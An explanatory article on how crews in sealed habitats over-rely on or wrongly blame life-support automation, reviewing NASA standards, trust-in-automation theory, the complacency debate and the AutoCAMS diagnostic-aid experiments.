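# Over-reliance on automation in closed environments, and blaming the machine without proof

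## Living on automated life support

A closed environment is a sealed place, such as a spacecraft, a submarine or an experimental habitat, whose occupants cannot leave at will and depend on machines to keep the air breathable. The life-support system is the equipment and control software that keep oxygen, carbon dioxide, pressure, temperature and humidity within safe limits. It runs day and night, mostly without human intervention. Occupants can rely on it more than its reliability justifies and stop checking it, or they can blame it when something goes wrong before anyone has shown that it was at fault. Psychologists and engineers have studied both errors for decades, though mostly in cockpits, cars and laboratory simulations. Few of their studies concern crews living in real isolation, and fewer still concern isolated crews who depend on artificial intelligence (AI).

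### What the system has to hold steady

The body responds to the partial pressure of oxygen, the part of the total air pressure that oxygen contributes, rather than to its percentage. NASA's *Habitable Atmosphere* (2023), a technical brief based on the agency's health standard, gives the partial pressure of inhaled oxygen as (total pressure − 47) × the oxygen fraction, in millimetres of mercury (mmHg). The 47 is the pressure of the water vapour that the airways add. At sea level the formula gives about 150 mmHg. If the cabin pressure halved and oxygen stayed at 21%, it would give about 70, but an instrument that measured only the percentage would show nothing unusual. NASA (2022) listed 145 to 155 mmHg as the normal target under the 2019 revision of its standard, and 127 mmHg as a lower limit that crews may tolerate for a week.

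Too little oxygen (hypoxia) causes headache, dizziness, poor colour vision and mood changes. It also dulls reasoning, sometimes without the person noticing, and NASA warns that people can mistake it for fatigue. The "time of useful consciousness" is how long someone short of oxygen can still act to save themselves. A US Federal Aviation Administration table, reproduced in a trade article on slow loss of cabin pressure (Code7700, 2015), gives this time as 20 to 30 minutes at 18,000 feet, 3 to 5 minutes at 25,000 feet and 15 to 20 seconds at 40,000 feet. A rapid decompression roughly halves the times at the two lower altitudes.

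NASA allows indefinite exposure to total pressures from 34.5 to 103 kilopascals; sea-level pressure is 101. A fast drop in pressure can cause decompression sickness, in which dissolved nitrogen forms bubbles in the blood and tissues. Below about 6.3 kilopascals, body fluids begin to vaporise.

Crews themselves produce carbon dioxide. NASA's *Carbon Dioxide (CO2)* (2023) gives a limit of 3 mmHg, averaged over an hour, which is roughly 3,900 parts per million at sea-level pressure. The dangerous levels are far higher. CDC's *Carbon dioxide* (1994) cites signs of intoxication after 30 minutes at 50,000 parts per million and unconsciousness after a few minutes at 70,000 to 100,000.

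In between, the evidence is less clear. Of 49 astronauts on early space station expeditions, 19 reported headaches, and reports became more likely as carbon dioxide rose. But weightlessness also shifts fluid towards the head and causes similar headaches. Findings on thinking and judgement conflict, and NASA cites three recent studies, including one of submarine officers, that found no clear decline at the levels usual aboard spacecraft and submarines. A headache or a bad decision is therefore weak evidence that the scrubber, the machine that removes carbon dioxide, has failed.

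### The chain of control

The main American carbon dioxide scrubber on the International Space Station (ISS) shows how the automation works. Cabin air passes through a drying bed, then through a bed of zeolite, a mineral that traps carbon dioxide, and returns to the cabin. Meanwhile, the machine heats a second zeolite bed and opens it to the vacuum of space, which draws off the gas trapped earlier. When the first bed fills up, valves switch the two beds' roles.

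Six links connect the air to the people responsible for it.

1. A sensor measures something, such as the partial pressure of carbon dioxide.
2. A controller compares the reading with a set point, the value it has to maintain, or steps through a fixed sequence like the swapping of beds. Many industrial controllers compute a correction from three terms: the present error, the error accumulated over time, and the rate at which the error is changing.
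3. An actuator (a valve, fan, pump or heater) carries out the command.
4. An alarm sounds if a reading leaves its limits. NASA's standard requires such alerts both in the cabin and remotely, along with continuous recording and live display of the main values.
5. The crew decide what the alarm means and what to do.
6. Ground staff, or shore staff for a submarine, study the data and advise, or send commands themselves.

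A fault can enter at any of them.

| Link | What can go wrong | What the crew may notice |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Its calibration drifts, or gas collects where no sensor sits | Normal readings in bad air, or bad readings in normal air |
| Controller | Someone enters a wrong set point, or the software runs a step at the wrong time | Equipment that obeys its commands while the air worsens |
| Actuator | A valve sticks, or dust damages a seal | A display of the commanded position, and no change in the air |
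| Alarm | The threshold lies too close to normal readings, or too far from them | Alarms without a hazard, or a hazard without an alarm |
| Crew | Someone misreads a display or leaves a valve shut after maintenance | Symptoms that look like a machine fault |
| Ground or shore staff | They work from old data or pick the wrong procedure | Advice that does not fit the cabin |

Very different causes can produce the same reading, which makes a fault hard to diagnose. If the carbon dioxide reading climbs, the sensor may have drifted, a valve may have stuck, or someone may be exercising. By NASA's figures, a crew member working out hard gives off about seven times as much carbon dioxide as one doing ordinary tasks. The automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a cabin leaks slowly, the pressure controller adds gas to replace what is lost, so the pressure looks normal while the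 tanks empty.

An alarm can sound when the condition it signals is absent (a false alarm) or stay silent when the condition is present (a missed alarm). Engineers can reduce one kind of error by moving the threshold, but this increases the other, and with an imperfect sensor they cannot eliminate both. They have little room to adjust the threshold for carbon dioxide on the ISS because typical levels fall on both sides of the 3 mmHg limit. *Carbon dioxide as a multisystem threat in long duration spaceflight* (Evans, 2025) puts the typical range at 2.3 to 5.3 mmHg.

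False alarms can outnumber true ones when faults are rare. In an invented example, a fault is present on 10 days in 1,000, and the alarm sounds on 95% of those days and on 5% of the others. The crew would hear nine or ten true alarms and about fifty false ones. About five in six alarms would be false, although most people would call the device 95% accurate, so it would be reasonable for the crew to learn to doubt it. Even a true alarm may not identify the cause. A "carbon dioxide high" alarm means that there is too much carbon dioxide in the air, but it doesn't show whether the scrubber has failed.

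### How much of this is automatic

Life support on the International Space Station (ISS) is less automated than one might expect. *Controls and Automation Research in Space Life Support* (Jones, 2019) traces half a century of NASA plans for a life-support system that would manage itself. NASA wanted supervisory control, in which a central computer adjusts the set points of all the separate machines, and software to detect a fault, isolate it and recover from it. Designers expected to build supervisory control into the ISS but found it infeasible in the early 1990s. In 2004 the specification for the station's water recovery system still required automatic fault detection, isolation and recovery, but two years later NASA deleted the requirement because it was too hard to implement. The station ended up with conventional low-level controllers, one for each process, much like those in the first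 closed-chamber test with people in 1966.

Some of the research succeeded on the ground, where layered control software ran a water recovery system around the clock for 16 months. Jones argues that so little of it reached orbit mainly because engineers have had about a billion cars on which to refine automation but only one operational life-support system of this kind, whose parts fail often and are hard to maintain. He is not neutral on the question, since in 2003 he and a colleague argued that simple controllers were adequate and that advanced ones added complexity without any clear gain in reliability. The deletion of the requirement is still a matter of record. The newest proposal in his review, from 2018, would stack control in four levels, from sensors and actuators up to the whole habitat, and use a Bayesian network (a model that weighs the probabilities of different causes) to isolate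 faults.

In 2025, Krishnan, Zhang and colleagues still described finding and handling faults on the ISS, known as health management, as heavily reliant on ground control. Their paper, *HabSim-HMS*, presents greater onboard autonomy using AI as an alternative, but one limited by the computing power aboard and the risks of integrating people and software. It introduces a simulated Moon habitat for testing such designs. The paper does not survey AI use aboard spacecraft, let alone submarines, or establish what crews were using in 2026. Researchers have tested diagnostic aids for life-support faults in simulation, including Daphne-AT, an assistant for handling spacecraft anomalies, and the decision aid in AutoCAMS, a simulated cabin-air system. For the ISS, at least, the safest reading is that machines regulate the air while people, mostly on the ground, diagnose faults.

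### When the ground is minutes away

That arrangement depends on quick conversation. A radio signal takes 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon and between about three and 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on its distance, and a question and its answer take twice as long. A crew near Mars would have time to ask about a slow fault but not a fast one. Even when Mars is closest, a reply would take about six minutes, longer than the 3 to 5 minutes of useful consciousness that the aviation table lists for 25,000 feet.

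In *Autonomous Mission Operations*, Frank, Spirkovska and colleagues measured how communication delays affect mission work. In May and June 2012, they repeatedly simulated two hours of a mission in the Deep Space Habitat, a mock spacecraft at NASA's Johnson Space Center in Houston. Four crews took part, each with a commander who had flown in space and three experienced trainers or flight controllers. Staff at eight consoles acted as mission control. The team mainly compared one-way delays of 50 and 300 seconds, because results at shorter delays were mixed up with the effects of training. At each delay, they ran one uneventful scenario, two with equipment failures and two with a medical emergency, first with tools like those used on the ISS and then again with new ones.

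The equipment failures were deliberately difficult. Half an hour in, a valve in a simulated water system jammed fully open. Forty-five minutes later, a power converter shut down, but the crew's display still showed its switch as on. With the old tools, the crew had voice links, static documents and a warning system that flagged single readings outside their limits. They had to turn to the ground for most of the expertise. The new tools added text messages, electronic procedures that both the crew and the ground could follow, and ACAWS, a program that compared test results with a model of the electrical system, marked components as good, bad or suspect, and recommended a procedure.

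With the old tools, the crews' average workload rose from 3.25 to 4.1 on a ten-point scale as the delay grew. With the new ones it stayed flat or fell slightly, a statistically significant difference. Both crew and controllers found coordination harder at the longer delay and easier with the new tools. The crews finished almost as much work in every condition, only about one task fewer at 300 seconds. Frank and colleagues suspect that the simulation was too easy and so understates the harm that delay would do on a real mission. Participants rated its realism at 3.1 out of 5 and usually had attention to spare.

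I would trust the finding about delay more than the one about the tools, if only the order of the runs had been different

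## Over-reliance and how it differs from justified trust

A crew using a diagnostic program like ACAWS, the one in the Houston simulation, has to decide each time whether to act on its advice or test it first. Tests take time, and with a good program most of them just confirm the advice. Over-reliance means relying on a system more than its reliability and the time and effort of checking it justify. Outcomes alone therefore don't show whether a crew is over-relying, because justified trust can still lead it to follow wrong advice, and over-reliance can go on for years without anything going wrong.

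### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Much of the vocabulary comes from Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 review of research on how people work with automation, which divided the subject into four categories. Use is when operators voluntarily switch automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on the people who have to work with it.

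Disuse commonly begins with false alarms, which often occur because designers set the threshold without considering how rare the hazard is. The crew in the earlier invented example had good reason to doubt their alarm. But if reading the gauge takes ten seconds and bad air can kill, an alarm that is right one time in six is still worth checking, and a crew that muted it would be relying on it too little.

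Abuse tends to leave operators with whatever work the automation doesn't do, and it can push them towards both misuse and disuse. The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described something similar in 1983. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, retell her argument that designers install an automatic controller because it does the job more reliably or cheaply than a person, and then ask a person to monitor it. They also leave that person the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, often without adequate support. Life support on the ISS is somewhat similar, since people still do most of the diagnosing, but that alone doesn't make it abuse. Many of those people are specialists on the ground, with far more support than the operators Bainbridge had in mind.

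Parasuraman and Riley give no measurement for the four terms, but they list factors that affect how well people monitor automation: their workload, the automation's reliability and consistency, and how noticeable the indicators of its state are. They also warn that individuals differ greatly, which makes it hard to predict who will use automation and when. An investigator can't infer a particular crew's actions from the design of their equipment.

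### Trust and reliance

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Trusting a machine means expecting it to help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you are vulnerable. Lee and See borrow a framework from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent people from acting on their intentions. For example, someone may intend to use an automated system they trust but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect whether people rely on a machine, however much they trust it.

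The difference between trust and reliance is even clearer in a sealed cabin. The crew has to breathe the air that the scrubber cleans, so they rely on the scrubber even if they distrust it. They can still choose how often to check its readings and whether to test its advice before acting on it.

Some trust is also unavoidable for such a crew. Lee and See point out that trust takes the place of supervision where direct observation is impractical, and guides people when a system is too complex to understand fully. The crew cannot see carbon dioxide building up, for example. It is useful to ask how closely the crew's trust matches what the equipment can do, which Lee and See call calibration. Trust that exceeds the equipment's capabilities is overtrust and may lead to misuse, while trust that falls short of them is distrust and may lead to disuse.

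Trust can also be too coarse. With poor resolution, in Lee and See's terms, a large change in what a machine can do produces only a small change in how much people trust it. With poor specificity, people trust or distrust the whole machine without distinguishing its functions and modes. In a slowly leaking cabin, for example, the crew would be right to trust the pressure controller to hold the pressure, but a normal pressure reading wouldn't rule out a leak, because the controller can mask one.

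Lee and See open with accidents. Pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course and ran aground. As an example of disuse, operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers. These cases come from ordinary workplaces, not isolated crews. They are also better evidence about behaviour than about trust, because a crew that fails to intervene may trust the machine, but may equally be busy, confused or unaware of what the machine is doing. Lee and See's framework allows for each of these explanations.

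Their definitions of misuse and disuse have a related weakness. Both describe failures, which occur when people rely on automation inappropriately (misuse) or reject what it can do (disuse). If "misuse" applies only once something has failed, the term excludes people who rely on automation badly without a failure, and people who relied on it sensibly but were unlucky come under suspicion.

### Complacency and automation bias

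Automation complacency is checking an automated process less often than a stated standard requires. If the standard calls for an hourly look at the carbon dioxide trend, a crew member who looks twice in a shift is complacent. Automation bias is relying on an automated system's output instead of examining the evidence oneself. Complacency concerns how people watch a process over hours or months, while automation bias occurs in a particular judgement. A crew member who reads "replace valve 3" and replaces it, even though a pressure reading on the next screen contradicts the instruction, shows automation bias.

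The resulting mistakes take two forms. In an omission error, people miss a problem because the system did not report it. In a commission error, they follow the system's wrong advice, as the crew member with the valve may have done. Researchers have measured checking rates and commission errors in simulated life-support control, and most of this work comes no closer to studying isolated crews.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias, which researchers had usually treated as separate subjects. Both affected experts as well as novices. Complacency appeared when people had several tasks at once and the manual ones competed with the automated one for their attention, and simple practice did not overcome it. Neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, and it occurred in teams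 as well as individuals, so a second crew member may not prevent it. They concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to both.

The experiments describe people who were busy with something else, whereas "complacency" ordinarily means smug carelessness. Someone who shifts their attention from a machine that rarely fails to a task that needs constant work may be making a sensible choice. Judging that choice to be wrong requires knowing how often they should have checked the machine.

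### How often a crew should check

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki's central argument in *Attention and complacency* (2000) is that calling people complacent means saying they check too rarely, which can only be judged against an optimal rate. A missed fault doesn't prove complacency, because someone who checks at the optimal rate will still miss some faults.

Suppose a fault shows on a display for ten minutes at an unpredictable time, and the crew's other work lets them check the display at most once every thirty minutes. They will catch about one such fault in three. When they miss one, an investigator would find that nobody looked at the display in time, even though the crew had checked it as often as they should.

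The optimal rate depends on what checks and errors cost. Take another invented case, in which a diagnostic aid names the faulty part in a life-support system and the crew can test the diagnosis before they start the repair. Let p be the aid's error rate, d the chance that a check catches an error, L the loss from a wrong repair and c the cost of the check. A check prevents the loss only when the aid is wrong and the check reveals it, which happens with probability p × d. Over many diagnoses each check therefore saves p × d × L on average, and checking pays when

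p × d × L > c.

Say that a check takes 2 minutes and catches 90% of errors, and that a wrong repair normally wastes 600 minutes of work.

| Aid's error rate (p) | Loss from a wrong repair (L) | Average saving per check | Cost of a check (c) | Does checking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 600 minutes | 2.7 minutes | 2 minutes | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 600 minutes | 0.54 minutes | 2 minutes | No |
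| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 minutes | 9 minutes | 2 minutes | Yes |

The figure of 10,000 minutes is how much work the crew would give up to avoid a wrong repair that endangers the air. There is no exact way to convert a danger to life into minutes, and people could reasonably choose a much larger number.

When a wrong diagnosis loses the ordinary 600 minutes, checking breaks even if the aid errs once in 270 diagnoses. If the aid errs only once in 1,000, a crew that never checks will save 2,000 minutes over 1,000 diagnoses and lose, on average, 540 that checks would have saved. When a wrong diagnosis eventually loses them ten hours, the fact that a two-minute check would probably have prevented it doesn't show that they should have been checking. But a crew that skips the check when the air supply is at stake is over-relying on the aid, even if every diagnosis turns out to be right.

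Real crews don't know p. They learn little from seeing 100 correct diagnoses in a row, since an aid that errs once in 200 would produce such a run about 61% of the time and one that errs once in 1,000 would do so about 90% of the time. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1 in 270, they would need about 800 diagnoses without a mistake. When the air is at stake, the break-even rate falls to 1 in 4,500 and they would need about 13,500. No crew is likely to see that many faults, so their confidence has to rest on someone else's tests. Even then, p may vary with the kind of fault. An aid could be excellent on common faults and poor on one that its designers never considered, which is Lee and See's point about specificity.

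The formula also omits any harm that checks do. If one check in 100 led the crew to reject a correct diagnosis, and each rejection lost them two hours, the average time lost per check would rise from 2 minutes to about 3.2. Checking would then no longer save time overall, even with an aid that errs once in 200.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies this kind of reasoning to real data. It sets out the best way for people to monitor a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated, and measures how inefficient participants' actual monitoring was. In data from earlier work, people whose automation had constant, high reliability monitored less efficiently. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, which doesn't fit the conclusion that they performed poorly because they were complacent. This appears to conflict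 with Parasuraman and Manzey's finding about practice, though more efficient monitoring need not mean that people catch more faults.

In that model, the best pattern was the same however reliable the automation was, whereas in the repair example reliability determines the best choice. The results differ because the two include different losses, and a model for a sealed habitat would need its own.

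### The dispute over complacency as an explanation

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, questioned whether complacency was a scientific concept. They used "folk model", a term from the philosopher Stephen Stich, to mean a common-sense explanation that doesn't explain how a failure came about. They argued that the word "complacency" replaces one label with another instead of breaking the problem into things one can measure, that no evidence could prove it false, and that people stretch it to situations it doesn't fit. They wanted researchers to study what people do and put less weight on inferred states of mind.

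In 2008 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied that a large body of experiments supports such concepts. They argued that researchers can measure the concepts through behaviour, bodily signals and people's own reports, and that the concepts are distinct from performance, falsifiable and useful for predicting how people and systems will perform. They defended mental workload, trust in automation and situation awareness, which is roughly a person's grasp of what is going on around them. They did not include complacency, so their reply supports it only indirectly.

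The charge of relabelling is hard to answer when the accident is the only evidence. Dekker (2015), in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, describes a circular argument that John Flach, another critic, had pointed out years before: the crew lost situation awareness because they were complacent, and we know they were complacent because they lost situation awareness. An independent record of what the crew did avoids this circularity. If a log shows that they checked the scrubber twice in a shift when the standard called for once an hour, that would be true even if the scrubber had run perfectly. To that extent, the defenders are right that complacency is measurable. But the log wouldn't show why the crew checked so seldom, because overwork, a badly placed display and indifference could all produce the same count.

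Whether an accusation of complacency can be falsified depends largely on whether anyone has stated a standard for how often the crew should look. Without one, an accuser can always say that they should have looked more often, and Dekker and Hollnagel's objection holds. The sampling model provides a standard against which the accusation can turn out to be false. It therefore supports the defenders' claim that such concepts can be tested, even though its result counts against complacency. Dekker writes that Moray and Inagaki had shown complacency to be "nonsense", but their argument shows only that the accusation remains unproven until someone has worked out the optimal rate.

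The most specific figures on prediction are for situation awareness. Endsley and Sasangohar (2025), in *Human factors and ergonomics*, say that the 2008 reply "thoroughly debunked" the critique. They cite Endsley's review of 243 studies. Of those that measured awareness objectively, 89% found that it predicted performance, with an average correlation of 0.46. That correlation is respectable for psychology, but it corresponds to only about a fifth of the variation in performance. Endsley is a leading defender of the concept, and Bakdash and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion in their own analysis. Endsley and Sasangohar reply that the Bakdash analysis overlooked which aspects of awareness should affect which aspects of performance.

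Even if the correlation is accurate, it concerns people's grasp of the situation, which is a different concept from complacency. A designer may learn from it that people with a poorer grasp tend to perform worse. But because it describes groups of people, it can't establish that a poor grasp caused a particular accident.

Dekker's evidence that people overextend concepts such as complacency and loss of situation awareness comes from accident reports and courtrooms. He says that US investigators combined the two to explain why an airline crew took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, an accident that killed 49 people. In a criminal case over an accident that killed two people, prosecutors argued that an operator was criminally negligent because the operator had "lost situation awareness". Dekker replies that such a "loss" is only the difference between what the operator knew then and what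 the accuser knows now, and that anyone can find one with hindsight.

Dekker chose these cases to make his point, and they don't show that the laboratory measurements are wrong. Carsten and Vanderhaegen (2015), who edited the journal issue, introduced the exchange in *Situation awareness*. They reported that Endsley denied that using the concept implies blaming the operator, and that she said it helps to diagnose how a system's design could improve. Her response is a fair account of how a researcher might use the concept, but it doesn't answer Dekker's worry about how a prosecutor might use it.

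Neither side has changed its position since. In their 2024 paper, Hollnagel and Dekker object to treating people as unreliable parts of a machine, and argue that systems work largely because people adapt when designs and procedures fall short. On that view, even a good checking schedule is an incomplete standard, because a crew member who skips a scheduled check to investigate an odd noise may find a fault.

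### What "the crew was complacent" would have to prove

An investigator who calls a crew complacent is claiming to know how often they checked and how often they should have. The word usually also implies that more checking would have prevented the accident, although in the repair example one check in ten misses the error. It also blames the crew, which implies that they had the time and information to do better. If managers had given them too many other tasks, or designers had placed the reading three screens down, Parasuraman and Riley's term "abuse" might be more accurate.

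An accident alone does not show whether the crew's trust in the automation was justified. Calling a crew complacent merely because they missed a fault is blame without proof, and so is blaming the scrubber merely because the air went bad. With good records, an investigator could make a narrower claim, for example, that the procedure required eight checks of the carbon dioxide trend, the log contains three, and the rise was visible for four hours before anyone responded. The crew could then dispute the log or explain what else they had to do in those four hours.

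## Automation bias in simulated life-support control

The most direct measurements of how people check a life-support diagnosis come from AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of the air system in a remote space capsule. In the main experiments, psychologists in Berlin gave engineering students a diagnostic aid that was right several times in a row and then wrong, and logged every reading the students opened before accepting its answer. Many students accepted the wrong answer, a commission error, and over half of them had opened all the readings that contradicted it.

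### The simulated cabin

AutoCAMS has five subsystems, which control oxygen, nitrogen (and with it cabin pressure), carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity. They run by themselves until something breaks. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) used a version in which nine faults could occur, all in the oxygen or nitrogen subsystem. A valve could block, leak or stick open, for example, or a sensor could fail.

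When a fault occurred, a red master alarm came on and a clock started. The operator had to work out the cause, pick the matching repair order from a menu, and control the affected subsystem by hand during the 60-second repair. The alarm turned green if the order was right. Otherwise it stayed red, and the operator had to keep the air within limits by hand until the right repair was complete.

An aid called AFIRA (Automated Fault Identification and Recovery Agent) could take over part of this work. It displayed a diagnosis as soon as the alarm came on. To verify the diagnosis, the operator clicked on tank levels, flow meters or history graphs, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. Each fault left its own pattern in these readings. Two readings were enough to confirm the simplest faults, and others took three or four. For the hardest, the operator also had to intervene twice and watch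 how the system responded, because two faults looked alike until then.

The operator had to divide their attention between checking the automation and two other tasks. Once a minute they had to record the carbon dioxide level, and about twice a minute they had to click an icon as soon as it appeared, supposedly to confirm the link with the spacecraft.

Manzey and colleagues worked out in advance which readings would show whether each diagnosis was correct. This gave them a standard for judging the students, which Moray and Inagaki had said was necessary before accusing anyone of complacency. The standard defines a full check but doesn't establish whether one is worth the time.

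### The first wrong diagnosis

The first experiment had 56 participants, none of whom had used AutoCAMS before. They spent a session of four and a half hours learning to diagnose faults by hand, and all passed a test at the end. On the second day, the researchers divided them into four groups of 14. The first group worked without AFIRA. For the second, AFIRA gave only a diagnosis. For the third, it also listed the actions to take, and for the fourth, it carried them out once the participant confirmed the diagnosis. The paper calls this last version "AI support", where AI stands for action implementation, not artificial intelligence. The researchers told the three groups with AFIRA that it was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should check its diagnoses before ordering a repair.

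The students then worked through five 40-minute blocks with six faults in each. AFIRA was available in the second, third and fourth blocks. Its first 18 diagnoses were correct, but the nineteenth was wrong, and 18 of the 42 students with an aid followed the wrong diagnosis. Thirteen of the 14 students without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly, so it was not especially hard.

The aid did harm on that fault but still helped over the whole run. Students working by hand diagnosed about 91% of the previous 18 faults correctly at the first attempt, while those with an aid got nearly all of them right. Including the fault that the aid got wrong, students made roughly 1.7 wrong diagnoses each without the aid and 0.4 with it. If every wrong repair does equal harm, the students were better off with AFIRA, even though 43% of them accepted its wrong diagnosis. That conclusion would change if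 the fault it misdiagnosed were also the one that could kill the crew.

The students kept checking the diagnoses, though they opened fewer readings as time went on. They mostly dropped readings that were useful but not necessary, and continued to open about 93% of those they needed for a full check. Manzey and colleagues accept that one could see this as efficient. Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed and only seven had skipped any.

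The rule about when checking is worthwhile depends on how many of the aid's errors a check catches, and the invented example assumed 90%. In this experiment, full checks caught the error in at most 24 of 35 cases, or 69%, because some of the 24 students who caught it may have made only a partial check. A crew that schedules checks on the assumption that anyone who looks will notice an error will overestimate how much protection the checks give.

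It also matters to anyone who reads a log after an accident. The log might show that a crew member opened all the right screens before ordering the wrong repair. The reader could fairly conclude that this person had checked, but not that they knew what the screens showed.

### Looking without taking in

The 11 students may have noticed the contradiction and believed AFIRA anyway, or they may not have noticed it. The timing of their clicks suggests they didn't notice. While AFIRA was right, students who later followed its wrong diagnosis spent about as long on each reading as students who later caught the error. When AFIRA was wrong, those who caught the error slowed down, while those who missed it kept their usual pace. But people naturally look longer at something they notice is odd, so the times show who noticed the contradiction, not why the others missed it.

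Manzey and colleagues designed their second experiment partly to settle this. They gave all 88 engineering students the fullest version of AFIRA. As soon as a student had accepted or rejected the critical wrong diagnosis, the simulation stopped and the student answered questions about what AFIRA had proposed, which readings they had opened, and how those readings related to one another. The researchers compared the answers with the click log.

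Eleven of the 88 followed the wrong diagnosis, by three different routes.

| Route to the error | What the log and the answers showed | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete checking | They had not opened every reading they needed | 6 |
| Looking without taking in | They had opened every reading but could not report correctly what it showed | 4 |
| Discounting | They had opened every reading, reported the contradiction, and followed AFIRA anyway | 1 |

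Three of the four students who checked the readings without taking them in said the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, as it would have been if AFIRA had been right. It had actually been much lower. The fourth had opened two readings but could not recall how they related. The one student who knew about the contradiction could not clearly explain why they ignored it. All but four of the 77 students who caught the error recalled every reading they had checked, so poor memory alone probably does not explain the difference.

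However, the students answered the questions after making their decision. A student who had just accepted a diagnosis that implied normal nitrogen flow might have seen the low value, given it little weight, and then remembered a normal one. Inattention seems the simpler explanation and fits the click times from the first experiment, but a questionnaire can't completely separate what people failed to see from what they failed to remember. The counts establish that the first two routes exist, and perhaps the third, but they are too small to show much about how common each would be in a working crew.

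Both experiments suggest that people who follow a machine's bad advice do not usually do so after weighing it against the evidence. The results also make "complacency" a poor label for everyone who followed the bad advice. In *Misuse of automation*, an earlier account of the second experiment, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey applied the word in its classical sense only to the six participants who had left readings unopened.

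A system that refused a repair order until the operator had opened the necessary readings would prevent operators from skipping them, but it wouldn't make operators take them in. Asking the operator to enter the nitrogen flow before confirming might help with that, because typing the number requires reading it. Neither measure would stop an operator who has seen that the readings contradict the aid but trusts the aid more.

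### What one failure changes

The second experiment also varied the students' history with AFIRA. Half of them saw it fail at the start of the session, and the other half saw no failure before the critical diagnosis. Within each half, some students had received five correct diagnoses by then and others had received 20. Each of the four combinations had 22 students.

Nine of the 44 students who had never seen AFIRA fail followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had seen it fail, a statistically significant difference. The number of correct diagnoses beforehand had no significant effect. Six students followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones and three did after 20, though one would expect the opposite if longer runs of success steadily made people more complacent. Twenty diagnoses over two hours is a short run compared with months aboard a station.

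All the students had been warned that AFIRA could be wrong. The half who then saw it give a wrong diagnosis became less inclined to accept its diagnoses without proper verification, an effect the warning alone had not had. Manzey and colleagues summarise two earlier studies by Bahner and colleagues that found a similar difference between participants who had seen the aid fail during training and those who had not.

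Students' trust in AFIRA then diverged from how much they checked its diagnoses. The researchers asked students in the two longer-running groups to rate their trust on a ten-point scale, and placed the question among 17 others to disguise its purpose. Among students who had seen no failure, trust rose over the first three blocks and fell sharply after the first wrong diagnosis. Among those who saw a failure at the start, trust dropped at once and was still low after five correct diagnoses. Manzey and colleagues estimate that about 20 correct diagnoses were needed to make up for the one failure, and these students' ratings never caught up with the other group's.

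Students who had seen a failure did not check less as their trust recovered. They opened 97.4% of the readings they needed, against 92.0% for students who had seen no failure, and the gap lasted for the whole session. This clearly illustrates Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance, and it suggests that a crew's answers to a trust questionnaire would be a poor guide to how carefully they check.

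Manzey and colleagues therefore cautiously suggest letting crews see their diagnostic aid fail during training. The suggestion is probably right for the kind of failure these students met. After seeing AFIRA give a wrong diagnosis, they were better at catching another one at most two hours later. The experiment did not test whether the lesson would last for months, or whether it would help with an aid that fails by staying silent.

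### How much the aid should do

In the first experiment, students were not measurably more likely to be misled when the aid did more of the work. Six out of 14 followed the wrong diagnosis when AFIRA gave only a diagnosis, seven when it also listed actions, and five when it carried them out. With groups this small, though, only a very large difference would have been detectable.

Other evidence suggests that the type of aid can matter. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 study by Sarter and Schroeder of pilots dealing with ice on the aircraft. One aid only showed the pilots where the ice was, while another also recommended a response. Both aids improved decisions when they were right and worsened them when they were wrong, but the aid that recommended a response did more harm. Pilots followed its wrong advice even though they could feel from the aircraft's movements that it was wrong.

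When a diagnosis was hard to verify, the AutoCAMS students with the fullest aid opened the readings but tended to skip the interventions that would have told the two possible faults apart. They also ordered the correct repair faster, in 21 seconds on average compared with 28 for the other two aided groups, and their oxygen levels were out of the target range for less time.

However, Lorenz and colleagues (2002) had found that a more automated aid could leave people better prepared for its failure. They used an earlier version of essentially the same task, with an expert system that stopped working completely in 10% of the trials. The lowest level of support was a computerised guide to finding faults, the middle level gave a diagnosis and advice on recovery, and the highest carried out the recovery unless the operator vetoed it. When the expert system failed, operators accustomed to the middle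 level slowed down more than those accustomed to the highest. Judging from the logs, this may be because operators who didn't have to carry out the recovery themselves had used the spare time to study the fault.

A difference in time pressure may help reconcile the two results. In the study by Lorenz and colleagues, the most automated aid gave operators a fixed interval in which to veto its plan. They had to wait anyway, so examining the readings didn't delay them. In the later experiment, students could confirm the diagnosis at once and move on, and those with the fullest aid did so sooner. Manzey and colleagues mention this difference, along with strong effects of practice in the earlier study. The pause before the aid acts may matter as much as how much of the task it automates, although neither experiment varied the pause on its own.

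In the last block, the researchers took the AFIRA aid away from the students. All three groups diagnosed faults faster by hand than they had in the first block. Students who had been carrying out the recovery themselves had also become better at keeping the oxygen within limits, while those whose aid had done it for them had become slightly worse. People can practise diagnosis by checking a machine's answers, but they seem to need practice controlling the oxygen by hand to get better at it.

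### How far the figures travel

The share of people who follow a wrong diagnosis varies widely, even within this one simulation.

| Participants | Followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|
| First experiment, no earlier failure | 18 of 42 (43%) |
| Second experiment, no earlier failure | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| Second experiment, one earlier failure | 2 of 44 (5%) |
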